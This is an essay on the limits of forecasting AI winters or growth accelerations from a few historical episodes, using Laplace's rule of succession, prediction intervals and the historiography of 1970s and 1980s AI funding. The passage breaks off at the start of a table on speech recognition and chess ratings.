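# Forecasting AI Progress from a Few Historical Episodes

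## What it means to forecast AI from a few past episodes

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a handful of past events. Nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do most intellectual work, so forecasters turn to the closest precedents, such as the slumps in AI research of the 1970s and 1980s, the railway and internet booms, and the Industrial Revolution, and expect the present to follow the same course. An *episode* is a period of history that counts as a single case in an argument about the future. The slump that followed the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules) is one episode, no matter how many companies failed during it.

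Forecasting AI from a few past episodes is reasonable enough, since forecasters have only the past to learn from. But people who do this arrive at opposite predictions.

### Two arguments with one form

In August 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-5 model to a cool reception, and within weeks newspapers were discussing a new *AI winter*, a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The basic argument was that AI has had two winters, so a third is due. *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?* (Kahn, 2025), by the AI editor of *Fortune*, gave a fuller version, comparing the triggers of earlier winters with recent news. It likened a 1969 book of mathematical proofs that discredited early neural networks to 2025 papers from Apple and Arizona State University that cast doubt on whether language models reason. It also likened official reports from 1966 and 1973 that harshly criticized AI to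 an MIT study that concluded that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing to raise revenue. Kahn stopped short of predicting a winter, but the Tribune's *The chill before the storm* treated winters as inevitable, and ITOps Times observed that people with "a cyclical view of history" were expecting another.

Crawford makes the opposite argument from a much longer history. *AI can dramatically expand human agency* divides economic history into three ages. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. "If this pattern continues", Crawford writes, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and he considers AI the best candidate for the technology behind it.

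One of these arguments ends in a freeze and the other in the fastest expansion in history, yet the reasoning is the same. The forecaster lists a few past cases, notes what came next in each, places the present among them and expects the same sequel. For the sequel to follow, five premises have to hold:

1. The episodes happened as described.
2. The forecaster did not pick them for how they ended.
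3. The present case is of the same kind.
4. The process that produced the episodes still operates.
5. There are enough episodes for the confidence stated.

A forecast can come true even when one of these is false, but then the past cases are not what made it right.

Both arguments rest on uncertain history. Sources disagree on the number of AI winters. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a forum essay, lists two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, while Kahn counts three and says the next would be at least the fourth. The growth argument depends on rates that no statistical office recorded at the time. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay that examined the available datasets, concluded that "we are in a state of significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates".

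Lists of past episodes also leave out relevant cases. A winter is by definition a boom that ended badly, so a list of winters contains no boom that ended well. A list of great accelerations omits the times when an acceleration looked likely but never came. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) describes one such time, the 1960s, when world population growth was nearing its peak, more people than ever were going to university, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. An economist of the time could have made a respectable case for a takeoff. It did not happen, and the 1960s do not appear in the story of the three ages.

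It is harder to settle whether the present is the same kind of period, because any two periods are alike in some ways and different in others. Kahn himself notes that governments paid for most AI research before the first winter and that the systems were mostly experiments, whereas private money funds almost all of the current boom and ChatGPT had an estimated 700 million weekly users by 2025. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-systems boom with the present one and finds a close parallel in the need for specialised hardware. But small firms sold the machines of the 1980s in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, whereas today's chips come from some of the world's richest corporations. Senator allows for three endings: disillusionment, a slow deflation to realistic uses, and an "explosion" in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as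 the internet eventually did.

The more careful growth forecasters say openly that they are assuming the process behind past episodes will continue. The economist Robin Hanson made the main attempt to extrapolate from growth eras in a 2000 paper. In the passage that Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, his dramatic conclusion applies only "if one takes seriously" the model of history as a series of growth modes, and if a new transition is likely to resemble the old ones. Other people tend to omit those conditions when they repeat the conclusion.

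The last premise concerns the number of past cases, and both arguments rest on very few. The three ages contain only two transitions. *The prospect of an AI winter* identifies two past winters and puts the chance of another by 2030 at 5%. Columnists who look at the same history call another winter inevitable, and two cases are too few to rule out either view.

### The terms, with examples

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups the present case with, and a *base rate* is the share of those cases that ended in a given way. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes a study by Gildea of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 investment booms that needed a large physical buildout, including British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. About three in four of these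 booms ended in a bust. The 200 booms are the reference class, and three in four is the base rate. A forecaster who compared AI with all the technologies in the study, or only with the handful that changed every industry, would be using a different reference class and would need its base rate instead.

A *regime* is a period in which one stable process generates the data. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that the US economy has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, so a forecast of 2 percent for the next decade would usually have been close. Those 150 years fall within Crawford's industrial age and include the arrival of electric power and the computer, neither of which permanently changed the growth rate. The same history can therefore support a forecast of steady growth or of acceleration, depending on how much of it the forecaster considers.

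A *structural break* is a change in the underlying process, after which relations estimated on earlier data no longer hold. For example, under the old economic structure, the expansion during Britain's Industrial Revolution would have made land scarce and raised rents sharply. *Explosive growth from substitution* notes that rents stayed nearly flat, probably because steam power let producers replace wood, fodder and farmland with coal. Someone who measured the link between growth and rents before 1750, even with perfect data, would have badly forecast rents over the next century.

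*Overfitting* means matching the accidents of past cases so closely that the match is little help in predicting new ones. For example, a rule that an AI winter starts every 13 years exactly fits the winters that began in 1974 and 1987, but some interval will fit any two dates. The rule also predicts a winter in 2013, one year after the computer vision breakthrough from which Senator traces today's AI. It predicts another in 2026, and a reader who first saw the rule that year, without knowing it had failed in 2013, might well have found it impressive.

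### Why stories about eras appeal

Both of the opening arguments are *regime narratives*, stories that divide history into eras and are used to predict which era comes next. They are attractive partly because they reduce seventy years of AI research, or ten thousand years of economic life, to a few named periods whose order supplies the forecast. When data are scarce, there is also little to contradict them. Three eras proposed on the basis of three estimates can't fail to fit those estimates, whereas three eras proposed for three hundred data points could turn out not to fit.

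One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* defended this kind of simplification against the paper's doubts by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people often forecast better when they set aside the particulars of a case and ask how similar cases turned out. A crude model of growth eras might therefore forecast better than a historian's detailed account of each era. But the commenter limited the claim to "at least, the immediate future", and Kahneman and Tversky's advice depends on having a supply of similar cases.

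The weak point is the boundaries between episodes, because whoever tells the history chooses them. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) compares how earlier studies divided AI history into "summers" and "winters". None of them counts the Semantic Web, a large effort to make web pages readable by software acting for its users, as a boom, and they generally class its most active years as a winter. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies on the Chinese business site Huxiu, divides AI's seventy years much more finely, into fifteen successive "narratives" such as expert systems, speech recognition and self-driving cars. Funding for individual narratives did collapse, with computer vision losing 67% and business-process automation losing 86% in two years, but total private investment in AI never stayed halved for long because investors moved to the next idea. If this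 division is right, the current narrative will end, but no general winter is due. However, private investment is a poor gauge of the 1970s, because the funding withdrawn then came from governments.

Equations do not remove the difficulty. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of technological booms. Each technology's level *y* grows according to

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/u),

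where *r* is its growth rate and *u* a ceiling. Growth is fast at first and stalls as *y* nears *u*, but progress in related technologies raises the ceiling and sets growth going again. A second group of equations links supply, demand and investment, so that heavy investment produces a glut and then a retreat. When Roman and Bertolotti joined the two parts, high investment or rapid spread between technologies could produce chaotic booms and busts. The combined model reproduced the boom-bust pattern in sales of non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, and from there they warn that AI could face a new winter.

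They showed that such cycles can occur if a market behaves as these equations describe. The claim that the AI market works like the market for digital collectibles is premise 3 again, and the mathematics can't establish it. The model also couldn't be used to predict when the bust would come, because in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later.

### Capability, funding, share prices and growth

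People who argue from past episodes also tend to switch between four quantities. *AI capability* is what the systems can do. *Research funding* is the money governments and companies spend on developing them. *Share prices* reflect what investors will pay for a claim on companies' future profits. *Economic growth* is the yearly rise in total output.

Writers use the word "winter" for different things. Lee (2025), in *Is an AI winter finally upon us?*, meant a slowdown in "tangible progress", not necessarily in investment. *The prospect of an AI winter* defines it as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) treats Nvidia's share price as the clearest indicator of optimism about AI. Morrow, in *The AI vibe shift is upon us*, offered winter, correction and bursting bubble as alternative metaphors. A winter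 by Lee's definition could arrive in a year of record spending, and one by the investment definition could arrive while the models were improving quickly. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) combines the early winters, data-centre spending, stock indices and an estimate that AI will add only 1.1 to 1.6 percent to US output over ten years in a single argument. Each point may be sound, but a stock-market crash would not confirm that estimate, and a small gain in output would not show that the models had stopped improving.

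In two past episodes, useful AI research continued after funding fell. Kahn recounts that US funding for neural networks largely ended after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, although researchers had already begun work on networks with several layers. The book's proofs did not apply to these networks, which are the forerunners of today's systems. During the second AI winter, according to Senator, statistical learning was beginning to emerge from the laboratories.

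Economic growth is even further removed from technical progress. Jones observes that desktop computer owners have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive as a result. He blames "weak links", the steps in a job that machines cannot yet do and that hold back the rest. IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power contributed to growth only after 1830 because the first industries to use it were a small part of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) similarly forecasts rapid advances in AI with modest effects on total growth for years.

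Forecasters who keep the quantities separate give very different dates for each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. This 69-year gap is wider than most disagreements about when advanced AI will arrive.

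In late 2026 the indicators conflicted. Crawford reports that in 2025 the evaluation group METR found that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. The pace has quickened since, and the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The developer Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to 虎嗅网, and AI companies were taking 82.7% of US venture capital. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covered 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service, but would have to grow by 64% a year to cover those committed for the next two years. Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) attributes the fall chiefly to the resignation of its chief executive,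 Jensen Huang, and the board's investigation into his conduct. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 103% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Anyone who had chosen Nvidia's share price in 2025 as the sign of an AI winter would have had to announce one that November.

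## How much two or three cases can show

We can test the fifth premise, that there are enough episodes to justify the stated confidence, with arithmetic alone. Suppose the other four premises hold, so that AI has had exactly two earlier booms, both ended in a winter, nobody selected them because of how they ended, and the present boom is of the same kind. How confident should a forecaster be that it will also end in a winter?

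### Laplace's rule applied to two winters

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the classic answer in the eighteenth century. According to his *rule of succession*, if an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* cases, the probability that it will occur in the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Two winters in two booms therefore give 3/4.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, describes a version by the philosopher C. D. Broad that needs no calculus. An urn holds three balls, two for the past booms and one for the present one, and a black ball stands for a boom that ends in a winter. Nobody knows how many balls are black, so none, one, two and three are equally likely. Someone draws two balls and both are black. That draw is certain if all three balls are black, but happens only one time in three if two are. The odds are therefore 3 to 1 that the remaining ball is black.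 Broad found that the answer is the same however many balls the urn holds.

With only two cases, the long-run share of booms that end in winters could be far from the estimate of 3/4. Laplace began from a *uniform prior*, the assumption that every long-run share *p* between 0 and 100% is equally likely before any cases are seen. After two winters in two booms, the probability that the true share lies below *p* is p³. Setting p³ to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives the ends of the *95% credible interval*, the range that contains the true share with 95% probability. It runs from about 29% to 99%. Gildea's 200 buildout booms also give an estimate of about 3/4, but their interval is only about 69% to 80%.

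With so few cases, relabeling one can change the estimate a lot. Historians dispute whether the slump of the 1970s was a general winter. If a forecaster recodes it as "no winter", the record becomes one winter in two booms, the estimate falls to 1/2, and the interval widens to about 9% to 91%. A forecaster with no cases would start from 1/2 and an interval of 2.5% to 97.5%, so the two booms leave the estimate unchanged and narrow the interval only a little.

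Two winters are also far from enough to show that a third is inevitable. It would take about 35 consecutive booms ending in winters to raise the bottom of the interval to 90%. Zabell also gives a formula for longer runs. After *n* cases that all went the same way, the probability that every case up to number *N* will do so is (n + 1)/(N + 1). By this formula, the chance after two winters that the next five booms all end in winters is 3/8. Even the 1,826,213 sunrises that Laplace counted in 5,000 years of history would give only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

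Under Laplace's assumption, the probability that *every* future case will go the same way is zero, however many past cases agree. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an alternative rule by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Zabell traces a remedy to Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, who in 1919 gave the universal claim some probability at the outset. If a forecaster gives "every boom ends in a winter" an initial probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over all possible rates, two winters raise the probability of a third to 15/16. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's assumption gets 3/4 from the same two winters, so the difference comes entirely from their initial beliefs.

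The argument for an acceleration is no stronger. Growth sped up at both transitions between Crawford's three ages, so Laplace's rule again gives a 3/4 chance of a speed-up at the next transition, with the same interval of 29% to 99%. The rule doesn't estimate when that transition will come or how large the speed-up will be. It doesn't estimate when a winter will come either, so a 3/4 chance that the boom eventually ends in a winter is compatible with the 5% chance that *The prospect of an AI winter* gives for one by 2030.

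### When the order of the cases matters

Laplace's rule applies only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Under the rule, the sequence "winter, winter, no winter" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The sequence "winter, no winter, winter" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. The only other order of two winters and one non-winter, "no winter, winter, winter", has the same probability.

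Nineteenth-century critics of the rule asked why anyone should treat events in nature like balls drawn from an urn. Zabell credits the philosopher W. E. Johnson with a precise answer in 1924, which was that the two are alike to the extent that the observer judges the cases exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti later showed that people who make this judgement must, if they are consistent, come to expect future frequencies close to past ones as cases accumulate. But they have to make the judgement first, and two AI winters in a row can't help them make it, because swapping the two leaves the record unchanged.

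One way to check whether AI booms are exchangeable is to ask whether the order of outcomes would matter in a record of two winters and one soft landing. Most people would be more reassured if the soft landing came last, because the way AI is funded has changed and investors may have learned from earlier slumps. If so, they don't regard the booms as exchangeable, and they can't justify using the 3/4 probability that Laplace's rule gives for a third winter after two. The logician John Venn objected to the rule by citing cases in which past successes make the next one *less* likely. AI winters might be such a case, if funders who remember two of them act in ways that prevent a third.

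Exchangeability is a bigger problem for the argument from growth eras, because that argument depends on the order of the eras. A forecaster who shuffled them would have no pattern to extend. If the forecaster asks only whether each transition sped up growth, the cases look exchangeable again, but this discards the growth rates that made the forecast dramatic.

### A range for the next value

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as how long a winter will last or how far investment will fall. For these the standard tool is a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the next observation with a stated probability. If the values follow a bell curve, the interval is

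mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n).

Here *n* is the number of past cases, and *s*, the sample standard deviation, measures how widely they are scattered. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the scatter of the new case itself and the 1/n for error in the estimated mean. The multiplier *t* allows for error in *s*, and with very few cases it is huge, because two values can easily fall close together by luck and make the scatter look far smaller than it is. For a 95% interval the figures are:

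| Past cases | t | Distance either side of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 15.6 × s |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.0 × s |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 × s |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 × s |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.1 × s |

With two cases, the formula reduces to the mean plus or minus 11 times the difference between them. The two winters in *The prospect of an AI winter*, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, each lasted six years. The difference is zero, so the formula predicts that the next winter will last exactly six years. If a historian moved the end of one winter by a year, making it seven years long, the prediction would become 6.5 years plus or minus 11, which ranges from no winter to one of more than 17 years. Nobody can date the end of a slump in confidence to within a year, so neither prediction is useful.

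The date of the next winter is even harder to forecast. Two winters have only one gap between their starting dates, 13 years. Calculating *s* means dividing by the number of values minus one, which here is zero, so the forecaster can't estimate the spread or calculate an interval. A third winter would supply a second gap, and the top row of the table would then apply.

A simpler calculation assumes exchangeability but not a bell curve. If *n* past values and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the next is as likely as any other to be the largest or the smallest. The chance that it falls within the range of the past values is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is one in three with two cases and one in two with three. Someone who predicts that the next slump will fall between the last two in severity will, on average, be wrong two times out of three. It takes 39 cases for the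 range of past values to have a 95% chance of including the next one.

### Twenty features and three episodes

Most people who argue from past episodes count outcomes and also look for features that the present shares with earlier booms, as Kahn did when he matched a critical book from 1969 with critical papers from 2025. A few such resemblances can look very persuasive, and it is easy to calculate how many would occur by chance.

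A researcher could compare three past booms, two of which crashed, by asking 20 yes/no questions about each, such as whether governments paid for most of the research, whether the technology needed special hardware, and whether a famous report attacked it. If the answers had nothing to do with how the booms ended, and each was a coin toss, the chance that the answers to a given question matched the outcomes of all three booms would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The chance that they were the exact reverse would also be 1/8, and a reversed match is just as easy to present as an explanation ("the booms that crashed lacked private funding"). On average, five of the 20 questions would therefore fit the outcomes perfectly, and the chance that at least one would is 99.7%.

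This is overfitting in its simplest form, and adding episodes quickly reduces it. With ten booms, the expected number of accidental matches among 20 questions is 0.04. With 58, the number of technologies in one study of speculative bubbles, it is about one in seven quadrillion. Real features aren't independent coin tosses, so the exact numbers will differ. A writer may also combine features ("special hardware *and* a critical report"), which creates more chances for accidental matches.

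Political scientists know this problem well. In Russia, the conditions named by rival theories were all present, leaving "more explanations than observations", according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Qualitative Comparative Analysis is a method that searches a modest number of cases for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Mkrtchyan and Thiem, who re-examine the problem, say many researchers have feared that the method would find explanations in random data if there were too many factors for the number of cases. Two of its users published benchmark tables in 2011 to guard against this.

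A forecaster can end up with features that fit by chance without trying 20 and reporting the five that fit. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith has the same problem if different data would have led to a different analysis that seemed equally reasonable. In one of their examples, a study linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. It found that arm size went with opposition to redistribution more strongly among men of high social status, and reported this as support for the theory, although it did not find that men with bigger arms were more opposed overall. For the American sample, the result became statistically significant only after the researchers dropped two survey questions that they judged unreliable there. Each choice was defensible, but Gelman and Loken point out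 that other results would have fitted the theory too.

The history of AI offers at least as many forks. If the second boom had ended gently, a believer in cycles could have called it a pause in a longer winter. If funding had held up while research stalled, the believer could have counted the stall as the winter. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, adds that the forks begin before any analysis, when someone decides how to record the data. One such decision, whether to code the 1970s as "winter" or "no winter", was enough to move Laplace's estimate from 3/4 to 1/2. Gelman and Loken say that such choices would do little harm if effects were large, samples big and measurements precise. The history of AI is close to the opposite extreme, with only two or three booms, disputed dates and several meanings of "winter".

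A feature may fit every case for a good reason and still not be the cause. In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson examined studies that infer causes by comparing a few historical cases, a method that goes back to John Stuart Mill. He found that these studies must assume that causes work without exception, that there are no measurement errors, that there is only one cause, and that causes do not interact. These assumptions fit AI booms badly. For example, a hostile official report might end a boom when a government funds the research but do no harm when private investors fund it. Comparing two AI winters could not reveal this interaction.

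### When a few cases are enough

A single case can still refute a universal claim. Electric power in the United States, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that every great technology permanently raises economic growth. One AI boom that did not end in a winter would refute the claim that every boom does, provided people agree on how to classify it, but it would not refute the claim that booms *usually* end in winters. A few cases can also suggest hypotheses to test elsewhere, a use that the MIT notes defend.

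A few cases can sometimes also support a general conclusion. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists accept the inference about bismuth after a few measurements but would reject the one about wax, because samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. In Norton's view, a fact about the material justifies the inference. "AI boom" looks more like "wax", since the label covers government laboratories of the 1960s, the sellers of expert systems and today's builders of data centres.

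Halley's Comet shows how much a mechanism can add. In 1705 Edmond Halley, who had compiled observations of 24 comets, concluded that those of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one object and predicted that it would return in 1758. The gaps between the three appearances were 76 and 75 years. A prediction interval based only on those two gaps runs from 1746 to 1769. Halley also knew of a comet in 1456, and including that extra gap narrows the interval to 1754 to 1760.

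But a list of 24 comets contains 276 pairs, so Halley could have found some evenly spaced ones by accident. He had a better reason than spacing to group these three sightings. He used Isaac Newton's theory of gravity to calculate the comets' paths, and the three paths nearly matched in several respects that would have agreed only by coincidence if the comets were different. The theory also showed that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the next return. Before the comet reappeared, three French mathematicians calculated the delay and predicted that the comet would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759. A German farmer spotted it on Christmas Day 1758, and it made its closest approach on 13 March.

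Even so, Halley grew more cautious about predicting the comet's return. Rigaud traced the wording through successive editions in *Some account of Halley's Astronomiae Cometicae Synopsis*. In the Latin text, Halley predicted the return "confidently". The first English translation had "I dare venture to foretell", and by 1715 this had become "I think I may venture to foretell". By then Halley had also found a comet in 1305, two intervals before 1456.

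Laplace meant his rule for someone who knew only how many times an event had happened. It gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, and later writers mocked him for it. But Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who knew the mechanism that governs the days and seasons.

To draw a strong conclusion from two or three episodes, a forecaster needs more than a plausible story about causes. The forecaster needs a mechanism supported by evidence other than the episodes it explains, as gravity was by the motions of the planets. The mechanism has to give a reason for treating the cases as one kind and for expecting the same process to operate now. Where circumstances have changed, it should also yield an estimate of how much that alters the result. And it has to make a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. Norton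 borrows a standard for this from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test *severe* if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it.

"Excessive promises lead to disappointment, and disappointment leads to cuts" is a mechanism of sorts, but it doesn't specify when the cuts will come, how large they will be or what level of promise is excessive, so almost any future slump would confirm it. Warren and Gildea's calculation of how fast AI infrastructure revenue must grow to cover the data centres already committed is much closer to what a forecast needs, because it is based on present costs and contracts and can be checked within two years. To forecast an AI winter from it, someone would still have to show how large a shortfall lenders and shareholders would tolerate before they cut off funds. Similarly, to support the argument for an acceleration, a forecaster would have to measure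 how much faster research goes when AI does part of it and how much of that gain survives the slower steps that machines can't yet do, and neither figure can come from the invention of farming or the steam engine.

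## AI winters: how many there were and what declined

If the slump of the 1970s is not counted as a winter, Laplace's estimate of the chance that the next boom will end in one falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Whether the slump counts as a winter is partly a question of fact, and the surviving records help answer it.

### The standard account

Most summaries list two winters. *AI winter*, an encyclopedia entry archived in 2014, dates them to 1974–80 and 1987–93 and adds several smaller episodes, such as the failure of machine translation in 1966.

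By this account the trouble began in Britain. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, so it asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and his survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). It divides the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or recognise speech, and category C was the use of computers to study the nervous system. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in both. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to join the other two into a single science. He found progress there so poor that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

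He singled out one general cause, the *combinatorial explosion*. The number of ways to combine facts or moves grows so quickly with the size of a problem that a method which works on a few toy blocks on a table fails on anything larger. British academics and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

In the United States, most AI funding came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which had given a few favoured laboratories large grants with hardly any conditions. During the Vietnam War, Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use. In the standard account, this restriction and the doubts Lighthill had raised made American funding scarce by 1974.

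The second winter followed the boom in expert systems. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes the collapse in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found that they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose system for configuring orders was the most celebrated example, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other firms could afford that. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for specialised AI computers. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle.

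### Haigh's case against a winter in the 1970s

Haigh accepts the second slump but not the first. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he looked for signs that the field had shrunk in the 1970s. He began with the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and about 23% a year afterwards, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

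Haigh's other source is Google's database of printed English, where the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. The only pause in its growth came in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

Haigh thinks people nevertheless remember a winter because ARPA's big informal grants went to only a handful of institutions. Any cut hurt those places most, and their researchers and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. He also thinks the story of two winters comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history.

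SIGART membership is a rather weak measure of how research was faring, though. Joining a society requires little commitment, and the group's own bulletin described American AI as including a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Computing as a whole was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. AI may therefore have done little more than keep pace with computing, but most people would not say that a field growing that fast was in a winter.

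### What the leading laboratories lost

Someone who believes in the first winter can reply that Haigh used the wrong measure by counting the people who received the SIGART newsletter. Ambitious AI research in the 1970s needed large, expensive computers, which MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had because ARPA paid for them. If ARPA had withdrawn its money, the most advanced work could have stopped however many people received the newsletter.

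The funding records support this reply only in part. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the flow of the agency's AI money to those three universities "did not cease or even diminish much" after 1969, although its managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. Pressure grew under George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. According to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he required every project to have milestones and deliverables, reduced funding for basic AI research, and drastically cut speech research. When a delegation of AI researchers told him his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, he called this irresponsible.

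Roland gives figures for DARPA's whole computing office, which also funded computer networks. In the early 1970s, about 60% of its money went to basic research and 40% to applied work. In the second half of the decade those shares were roughly reversed, and Heilmeier held the total flat. If the whole shift happened under him, basic research lost a third of its funding. American consumer prices rose by about 13% between 1975 and 1977, so after inflation basic research would have lost about 40% and applied work would have gained about a third.

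That is a serious cut for a laboratory that depended on funding for basic research. But *The prospect of an AI winter* defines a winter as a halving of investment, and this cut was smaller. Some of the money also moved to other AI projects. Heilmeier promoted specialised AI computers and a simulated naval command centre while cutting speech research. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, go further and conclude that DARPA's turn towards applications led to more AI funding. Their example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme to which the agency committed $1 billion. Because that programme dates from 1983, it can't show that the laboratories escaped a cut in the 1970s.

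In the first winter, then, support collapsed in Britain and research shifted from basic to applied in the United States, but people kept entering the field. According to Haigh, even the British collapse had a local motive, since Lighthill's report was meant from the start to justify withdrawing funds from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

The causes also don't fit very well with the usual reason for predicting a third winter, which is that excessive promises bring disappointment and then cuts. That pattern describes the speech programme, whose managers disagreed about whether it had met its targets, and to some extent Britain. But Congress restricted military research because of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's influence over universities, so AI researchers would have had to rewrite their grant proposals even if they had kept every promise. Haigh dates the law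 to 1973, whereas the National Research Council dates the original restriction, the Mansfield Amendment, to 1969, more than three years before Lighthill's report appeared. Congress soon repealed the amendment, but the Defense Department kept following it.

### The slump after 1987

Haigh describes the second winter as a "two-decade slump", much longer than in the usual accounts. The entry archived in 2014 ends the winter in 1993, and later summaries extend it to 2000. By 2010, printed references to artificial intelligence were less than a third as common as at their 1980s peak, and were still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010.

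Any forecast based on past winters depends heavily on when the second one ended. Two winters of six years each gave a prediction of exactly six years for the next. If the second lasted from 1987 to 2000, the same formula gives 9.5 years plus or minus 77. If Haigh is right on both counts, there has been only one winter, which is too few to estimate the spread.

Federal spending on AI research was still rising a year after the winter is supposed to have begun. Figures from the National Research Council put the total, including Strategic Computing, at $106 million in 1984, $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. DARPA's spending on basic AI research did drop in 1988, from $44 million to $36 million, but civilian agencies raised theirs by slightly more. That series stops in 1988, but a partial one for the 1990s shows a clearer decline. DARPA's basic budget for information sciences, which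 covered AI along with some other work, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Private funding fell sooner, as the makers of AI hardware and many of the expert-system start-ups failed.

The number of people working on AI is harder to trace after 1987. In 1991 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study, which suggests that the field was not dying. Haigh also notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He suspects that the printed references understate how well teaching and research held up.

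Use of the name "artificial intelligence" also declined. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh treats AI as a brand and argues that whether a project carried the name depended more on the people, institutions and funders involved than on the technical content. After the 1980s many researchers avoided the name. Work on neural networks, the technology behind today's systems, continued as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", so a count of the words "artificial intelligence" in books would miss it. The apparent decline also depends heavily on the indicator used. The number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although a change in the rules on patenting algorithms accounts for some of the increase.

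### Whether the machines stopped improving

Speech recognition and computer chess have performance records that span both slumps. The National Research Council lists the vocabulary sizes of successive speech-recognition systems, and chess programs earned ratings by playing against people in tournaments. On the American rating scale, an ordinary club player might have 1,500 points and a master has at least 2,200.

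| Date | Speech recognition | Chess rating (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
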